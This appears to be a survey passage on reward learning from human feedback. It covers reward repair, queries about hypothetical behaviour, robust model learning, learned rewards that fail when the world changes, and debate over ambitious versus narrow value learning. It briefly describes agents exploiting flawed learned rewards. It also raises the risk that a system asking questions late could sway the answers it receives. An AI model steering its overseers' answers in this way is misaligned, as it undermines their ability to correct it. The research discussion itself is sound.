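In a summarisation test, summaries from a conventionally trained model beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Moving the anchor alone raised this to 67.5%. Adding the corrected reward model raised it to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Each figure comes from a single run, and a larger reward model judged the summaries. The results are better evidence for moving the anchor than for correcting the reward model by reweighting. However, moving the anchor also lets the policy go further from the behaviour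 that people labelled.

### When mistakes can wait for correction

Asking about current behaviour corrects a mistake only after the policy has made it. Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting where correcting mistakes afterwards is acceptable, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system pursue it robustly.

A later note, *Low vs high stakes alignment*, restates the condition. Developers keep deploying the system and retraining it on all data except those from roughly the last one to three months. The stakes are the largest difference in utility that the system's choice of a single action now could make, if it behaved well from then on. If the stakes are small enough, developers can tolerate mistakes and then train the system not to repeat them.

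If one decision can lose at most s and the system makes m decisions before the next correction, its mistakes in that time lose at most ms. A system that answers 10,000 questions a day and goes two months without correction makes 600,000 decisions. If a bad answer can lose at most ten cents, the total loss is at most $60,000. A system that could destroy the only copy of a hospital's records doesn't meet the condition, even if it makes only one decision a year.

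The total also depends on how many corrections the system needs, because retraining may lead the policy to a different overestimate. The food-collecting robot loses 11 by trying a bad pear once, which matters little if it has many trips ahead. But if the pear is poisonous, a correction after the first trip comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Repairing a reward function

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use feedback to correct a reward function that somebody has already written. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats these steps:

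1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original reward function, using all the comparisons so far.

Training on the comparisons includes two penalties. The first keeps the correction near zero for behaviour in pairs that the original reward function already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits reward functions whose main faults are overestimates. The penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the method can also correct underestimates.

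Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the answers are error-free and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best, that the comparisons cover all pairs of behaviours the two policies can produce, and that the correction agrees with every answer.

The team tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks with simulated answers. After two updates, it outperformed every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where it matched the best one. In a larger test with nine runs per task, no alternative did significantly better once feedback had begun. The method also outperformed policies that were only held close to the reference policy. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, because it is there to provide contrasting behaviour, not to set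 a limit. The original reward function had to contain some information about the goal. When the team started with a random neural network as the reward function in the tomato task, the method didn't find a near-optimal policy.

They then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test by training new policies on the finished reward functions. The new policies were nearly optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, a better result than McKinney and colleagues got with reward models learned from scratch. One possible reason is that the repair method trains a new policy in every round, so people judge newly trained policies while there is still time to correct the reward function.

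Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. They therefore recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. A repaired reward function may be reliable only for about as much optimisation as was used during the repair.

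### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) ask for feedback before the policy moves. Their system first learns how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour collected without human involvement. It then invents sequences of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It chooses a policy to use only after learning from these answers.

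Their example is a runaway train. Suppose that in every common situation, either one track is empty or the train's current track has fewer people than the other. A person who wants to minimise deaths and a person who refuses to divert the train towards anyone would make the same choices in all of these situations. To tell the two apart, the system has to ask about a rare situation where both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

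Choosing questions by their value of information would require knowing the environment the system will work in later, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler aims. The system invents behaviour that

- makes several reward models disagree, because the answer is likely to change them;
- gets the highest predicted reward, which can expose overestimates;
- gets the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe behaviour;
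- differs as much as possible from behaviour the person has already labelled.

For each aim, it picks the behaviour τ that maximises

usefulness(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of that behaviour under the learned model of the environment. If λ is zero, the system may invent scenes that a person can't understand or that would never happen. If λ is high, it asks only about ordinary behaviour. The food-collecting robot could use this method to ask about the pear without risking a trip. But a model learned while the wall was there would give almost no probability to walking through it, so with a high λ the robot would never ask.

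Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on recognising handwritten digits, moving around a two-dimensional space and driving a car in a video game. The method achieved at least twice the final performance of earlier methods when the system later started from different situations. In the navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe situation, and the final policy never entered one. The earlier methods learned to recognise none of them, and their policies failed 75% of the time. These results depend on a good model of the environment and on people judging imagined behaviour as they would real behaviour, which simulated users do automatically.

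### What each safeguard gives up

Suppose the food-collecting robot makes 100 trips after somebody removes the wall, and the pear is worth either −10 or 10. The table compares the total returns of the approaches, assuming the user answers correctly and leaving out the burden of answering.

| What the robot does | Total return if the pear is worth −10 | Total return if the pear is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
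| Trusts its guess of 4 and never updates it | −700 | 1,300 |
| Assumes the worst about the pear | 400 | 400 |
| Stays on the routes its user has judged | 400 | 400 |
| Tries the pear once and asks afterwards | 389 | 1,300 |
| Describes the pear route and asks first | 400 | 1,300 |

Pessimism and staying close need no new labels, but with either one the robot gives up 900 if the pear is good. If the robot instead tries the pear and asks afterwards, it loses only 11 if the pear is bad, as long as it can still make the other 99 trips.

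Asking first looks best when there is only one thing to ask about, but a language model can give an enormous number of different answers, and asking about them in advance takes up people's time even on answers the policy would never have given. Asking about current behaviour avoids this waste but can still require many questions. Reward repair used 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the answers partly because getting so many from experts would have been too expensive. Each round also has to wait for the system to train a new policy, which slows development even when the answers arrive quickly.

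## When the task, the world or the situation is new

Feedback on what a system does now can leave some errors hidden, no matter how much feedback people give. Suppose a hospital plans treatment with a computer model of its patients, and has only asked for plans that keep blood pressure up. A model that predicts blood pressure well and everything else badly will produce good plans, and doctors who see those plans succeed will have no reason to doubt it. The model's other errors start to matter when the hospital treats a patient for whom something else is more important than blood pressure.

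### One model for several goals

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, study this problem. They learn how patients respond to treatment and use the result to plan. They keep the model simple so that doctors can inspect it, which means that it can't match the truth everywhere. They know the reward function, a weighted sum of two goals such as shrinking a tumour and avoiding side effects:

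R_w = w R₁ + (1 − w) R₂.

The weight w can change after training.

Many models can lead to equally good decisions at the current weight, and decision-focused training doesn't favour those that would also work at other weights. In the team's cancer simulations, several decision-focused models produced very different returns when the weight changed.

Sharma and colleagues use this freedom to choose a model that also suits the weights they expect later:

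maximise over θ the average over w of J_w(θ), subject to J_w₀(θ) ≥ δ.

Here J_w(θ) is the true return, at weight w, of the policy that scores highest under model θ. The present weight is w₀, and δ is the lowest acceptable return at that weight. (The paper's main formula has a minimum, but the surrounding explanation requires a maximum.) The designer only has to give a range of future weights, and the method treats them all as equally likely.

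In a simple test, an agent moves across a plane in steps of 1.5 along one axis and 5 along the other, but its model has to use the same step length for both. The present reward depends only on the axis with short steps, so decision-focused training learns a step length near 1.5. The other reward grows along the axis with long steps up to an edge at 13, and beyond the edge it is −201. A model with a step length of 1.5 predicts that eight steps along this axis are safe, but the third step crosses the edge. If this other reward gets even a fifth of the weight, the reward for each step beyond the edge is about −36. Across the range of weights, the robust model did nearly as well as any model with a single step length could, and it lost almost nothing at the present weight. Ordinary estimation, which learns the average step length of 3.25, did better than decision-focused training when the weights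 changed, but worse than the robust method.

The cancer simulator models brain tumours during treatment with the drug temozolomide, and the policy decides at each step whether to give a dose. The weight on shrinking the tumour was 0.75 during training and ranged from 0.5 to 1 afterwards.

| | Ordinary estimation | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted drug concentration | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |
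| Learned effect of elapsed time on the concentration | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Tumour reduction, patients limited to 4–6 doses | – | about 20% | about 35% |
| Tumour reduction, patients who tolerate more | – | about 50% | about 50% |

Even with no floor on the present return, the robust model kept 95% of what the decision-focused model achieved at the training weight. But it is still wrong about the drug. In the simulator, elapsed time has no effect on the concentration, as ordinary estimation found. The robust model overestimates the concentration late in treatment, so it recommends holding back doses when side effects carry more weight. The decision-focused model makes the opposite error and recommends more aggressive treatment. The robust model's errors therefore do little harm at the weights the designer listed, but they might do as much harm as any other model's if patients began to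 care about a third goal, such as the number of hospital visits.

The team also used records of 5,939 real intensive-care stays involving low blood pressure, with 2,000 for training and 2,439 for the final test. One goal covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the other covered oxygen levels and consciousness. Training put all the weight on the first goal. For patients in a coma, the team then moved three-quarters of the weight to the second. The robust model had the highest estimated return across the range of weights, while the decision-focused model's return fell sharply as the weight moved away from its training value. Ordinary estimation was less sensitive to the weight, but its returns were low throughout. These returns are estimates from old records, since nobody used the models to treat patients. The team barred the policies from choosing treatments that had a probability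 below 3% in the records.

The paper's theorem adds less than its experiments. It bounds the error in predicted returns. For a decision-focused model at a new weight, the bound is γ r_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 that is 90 r_max, but no return can exceed 10 r_max, so the bound is uninformative. The robust model's bound is ε/(1 − γ), which is useful only if training has made the model's error ε small at that weight. In a simulated world with 20 situations, ε was small enough at some weights to guarantee that the robust model's error was below the decision-focused model's measured error.

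These results concern a learned model of the world and a known reward function, so they apply to reward learning only by analogy. Sharma and colleagues learn what determines which states a policy visits, and then the rewards change. In reward learning, the system learns the rewards, and a change in the world, such as the removal of a wall, alters which states the policy visits. A designer could copy the robust objective by choosing the reward model with the best average return over a range of possible worlds, while requiring a minimum return in the present one. But Sharma and colleagues can calculate each return because they know the rewards, whereas a reward learner would have to average over candidate reward functions. Ellis and colleagues' method of choosing questions for a target setting is a step towards this. Extending the range to every possible world and task would bring back the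 strictest standard of equivalence, under which the learned reward function can be wrong only by a constant.

### Rewards that depend on the old world

There is a long-standing reason to expect learned rewards to survive a change better than learned behaviour does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument that a slight change in the environment can make a policy unusable without affecting what the person wanted. This is true of the person's actual reward function, but a learned one may also contain facts about the environment it was learned in.

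Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found an example on a small grid. A goal block appeared at random in one of two corners, and the agent got a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The team trained a reward model on the exact rewards, then measured how sensitive its output was to each pixel. It seemed to depend on whether a goal block was visible after the move. They tested this with pictures that the game would never produce:

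- With no goal block anywhere, the reward model gave a score near 1, though the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave a score near 0.
- With many goal blocks, it gave a negative score.

The reward model had learned to give reward when no goal was visible. In the original game, the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it, so a million more correct labels from that game would have fitted both this rule and the correct rule equally well.

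When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners, the reward model's scores were badly wrong, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal scored about 0 and everything else scored slightly less, so the goal still ranked highest. The failure they warn about is hypothetical. If the grid contained an object that removed every goal block, an agent trained on the reward model would go straight to that object, for a true return of 0.

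Michaud and colleagues found another false cue in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 712 points with the display and 540 without it, compared with 1,746 and 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. Since the policy trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, noise in the learned reward can't explain the whole drop. They conclude that examining a reward model can reveal what it depends on, but doesn't reliably predict whether it will still lead to good behaviour after a change.

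The way people make comparisons can also tie a learned reward to the old world. The usual assumption is that someone comparing two clips adds up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider what happens if people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this describes real choices better. The function that training recovers is then the *optimal advantage*,

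A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max over a′ of Q*(s, a′),

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in each situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

If developers mistake this function for a reward function and train on it in the same world, little goes wrong. No action scores above 0 and every situation has one that scores 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy reaches it only by always choosing a best action. The function also makes learning faster, because the system gets immediate feedback on how good each decision was.

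Errors in the learned function can still cause trouble, because comparisons don't determine the constant added to its scores. If the scores are slightly too high, the system may loop forever to collect them instead of finishing the task. If they are slightly too low, it may finish when it should carry on. Across 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better approach was the one expected from this explanation. Adding clips in which the task had already ended reduced the problem.

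Knox and colleagues mention changes in the world only in passing, but their effect can be worked out from the formula. Suppose the food-collecting robot stands at a junction, with the apple, worth 3, to the left and the corn, worth 2, to the right. Turning left has an advantage of 0 and turning right has an advantage of −1. Once the robot reaches either food, collecting it is the best action, so that also has an advantage of 0. The learned function therefore ranks turning left above turning right but doesn't record what either food is worth. If somebody swaps the foods, a robot that uses this function as its reward still turns left and gets 2 instead of 3, while a robot that had learned what each food was worth would turn right.

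Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide direct evidence of this failure, though they learned from demonstrations and not from comparisons. When they let the learned reward depend on both the situation and the action, their method recovered the demonstrator's advantage. To separate the reward from the world, they split the learned function into

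g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where h absorbs the potential shaping that the old world adds. After training, they kept only g, which depends on the situation alone.

They compared the two kinds of reward by changing the world and training new policies. In random worlds with 16 situations, a policy trained on g did as well as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on the other kind was only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze, the team moved the wall so that the route to the goal ran on the right instead of the left. Only policies trained on g reached the goal consistently, because rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. The team also shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. Trained on g, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its back legs, and scored 130. It scored 316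 when trained on the true reward, and −59 with a policy copied from the demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the situation and the world is sufficiently connected, a situation-only reward that leads to the right behaviour in one world does so in every world. The proof assumes that the behaviour is right in every situation of the first world, so it covers new routes between situations but not situations that nobody demonstrated. A situation-only reward also can't account for what people care about in the actions themselves, such as the effort a movement takes. On a running task with no change in the world, the score fell from 1,840 to 892 when the team restricted the reward to the situation.

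A person's mistaken beliefs about the world can also distort the learned reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine somebody who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid but wrongly believes that the left edge leads round to the right, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the robot knows the grid and assumes that the person does too, it concludes that something on the left is valuable.

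Their remedy is to explain each choice by the rewards in the clip plus a separate term V for what the person expects to happen afterwards:

score of a clip = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(last situation).

The system learns r and V together and then keeps only r. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who had the same goal on a grid of 25 squares but different beliefs about its edges. The method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. Comparing clips that end in the same square made learning faster, because V then cancels out. A designer who expects the world to change could therefore choose comparisons with matching endings, even if others would help more with the present decision.

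### Situations that are new to people as well

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the true reward function before anything changed. The user of the food-collecting robot also had an opinion about pears before the robot asked. People may have no existing opinion about situations far outside their experience.

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes two extremes of how an AI system could learn what someone wants. In *ambitious* value learning, the system would learn a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died. Its plans for the coming years might be very different from those the person would have chosen. In *narrow* value learning, the system would learn the goals a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug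 without introducing others.

Ambitious learning has to answer questions on which people are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubts that there is a unified fact about "what I want" in many of these cases. Ambitious learning also has to cover technologies nobody has foreseen and the question of which creatures matter. Most work on learning from demonstrations and preferences has the narrow aim, and even methods like that of Fu and colleagues are meant to generalise only modestly.

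The choice between ambitious and narrow learning is separate from the choice of where to collect feedback. A kitchen robot can learn about every food in advance without learning anything about its user's deeper values, and an ambitious system could ask about those values one decision at a time.

A related problem arises when the categories in which people expressed their wishes stop fitting. Alignment researchers call this *model splintering*. For example, many people in the past valued honour, but the idea has since divided into several more specific ones, and it isn't clear which of these someone who valued honour should value now. People may have to decide what they care about, and collecting more labels under the old heading won't make that decision for them. More labels can fill an ordinary gap in the data. If a classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs, a white cat may confuse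 it, but "cat" and "dog" still mean what they did before, so anyone can supply the right label.

Splintering might be easier to manage than the full problem of ambitious learning, since a system would need to handle only the divisions it encounters. Each one would also be a natural point to act cautiously or ask. The natural way to extend a category can still be wrong. Suppose a factory robot sorts two kinds of object into separate bins, and the manager puts one of each in a display case for visitors. The objects in the case fit the robot's categories perfectly, but nobody wants the robot to sort them. A robot that doesn't keep track of display cases would not recognize that it should ask.

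### The case for learning values in advance

The argument for collecting broad feedback early has four steps:

1. A capable system will reach situations that its feedback didn't cover, some of which its own actions will create.
2. In some of them, it will have to act before anyone can answer a question, and nobody will be able to undo the result.
3. What it does there depends on how its reward model extrapolates, and feedback on earlier behaviour may hardly constrain this.
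4. People should therefore give feedback on such situations before the system meets them.

Michaud and colleagues' grid experiment supports the third step, at least for small models. For the reward model to learn the right rule, its training data would have had to include some pictures from outside the game. In many cases the conclusion doesn't apply to a pessimistic system, because it can stick to familiar options. But sometimes every option is unfamiliar, including doing nothing, as when a self-driving car's brakes fail on a crowded hill and it can't wait for instructions.

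The argument also assumes someone can think of the right situations in advance. If designers could have listed the ways a goal block might disappear, they would probably have noticed the flaw in their data. Broad feedback takes a lot of effort to collect, and most of it will concern things that never happen. Reddy and colleagues' method for inventing hypothetical behaviour reduces this difficulty, but it relies on a model of the world as it is now.

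Better tools could weaken these objections, which are about cost and foresight. A deeper objection is that people's answers about very remote situations may not be evidence of what they will want when they get there. Someone who has never used a new technology may describe a preference they would abandon within a week of using it.

### The case for learning them as needed

The opposing argument also has four steps:

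1. People can judge a situation better once they face it than when somebody describes it long beforehand.
2. The system can recognise when a decision depends on something it hasn't learned.
3. It can then ask, or do something safe until it gets an answer.
4. Feedback on situations as they arise is therefore worth more than early feedback on remote ones.

Christiano's defence of narrow learning supports this position. People already have some clear goals that apply in unfamiliar conditions, such as keeping effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. A system that learned these goals could pursue them with all its ingenuity and leave the resources under human control. It could keep gathering feedback as its relationship with people changed, so it wouldn't have to settle in advance how they would resolve conflicts among their values. It could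 also help people work out what they want over the long term by correcting errors in their reasoning that they would recognise as errors.

The system would still need to robustly understand ideas like "meaningful control", which may themselves become ambiguous in new situations. A company's directors might formally approve every decision but understand none of them, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as control. So a system that learns values as needed must still learn some of them correctly in advance, though far fewer than ambitious learning requires.

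The second step is the weakest. A system that relied on Michaud and colleagues' reward model would have had no reason to ask about a grid without a goal, because the model scored it as a success. Measures of uncertainty catch many such cases, but nobody can promise they will catch them all. Asking late also gives the system more opportunity to influence the answer, as the child did by choosing which parent to ask.

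Christiano raises a further objection to the narrow approach. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people could, and people will eventually want to use them. Knowing somebody's goals for this week may not be enough to choose among such plans. Christiano replies that people working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, so they would need help only with short-term goals. Christiano expects narrow learning to make the control problem much simpler, but adds that its relationship to that problem is not well understood.

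### When there is no preference to find

Some writers doubt that people have settled values about very unfamiliar situations at all. If they are right, broad data can't do what its supporters hope:

1. Learning from feedback means estimating a preference that exists before anyone asks about it.
2. In some very unfamiliar situations, people have no such preference, and their answers depend on the wording, the order of the questions or whom they last spoke to.
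3. More answers then give a more precise measurement of how people respond to being asked in a certain way.
4. No amount of feedback collected in advance can therefore reveal what they want in those situations.

Suppose a person choosing between two futures, A and B, picks A 80% of the time under one wording and 20% of the time under another. If all the feedback uses the first wording, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score higher than B's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If it all uses the second, B scores higher by the same amount, and an even mixture gives them equal scores. A thousand answers give a more precise result than ten, but the result still depends on the mixture of wordings the designer chose.

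A designer can respond by building a preference where none existed. The post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* treats a person's values as contradictory and incoherent, and tries to extract one consistent reward function from them. Any such procedure needs a way to decide which of the person's conflicting reactions should count for more. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the underlying difficulty. To judge one supposedly final value against another, a system seems to need a further standard, which would then be more final than either. If the designer supplies that standard, the resulting reward function partly reflects the designer's values.

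The argument applies only where the second step is true, and it's easy to overestimate how often that is. Many situations are new to the system but familiar to the people it serves. Swapping the apple and the corn changed the robot's world but not its user's tastes, which the robot could have learned by asking earlier. People may also have firm views about how to settle a question when they have none about the answer. Someone who doesn't know what they think about a new medical technology may be certain that they want time to decide and don't want their software to decide for them. Feedback collected in advance can teach a system those preferences.

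Broad questioning can also show where preferences are unsettled, if the system records how it asked each question. A person who is indifferent between A and B would choose each about half the time under both wordings, whereas the person in the example does so only when the two wordings are averaged. A standard reward model gives the two futures equal scores for both people. An indifferent person is content with either future, so the system can pick whichever is easier. If the person hasn't made up their mind, the system has a reason to keep both futures possible for as long as it can.
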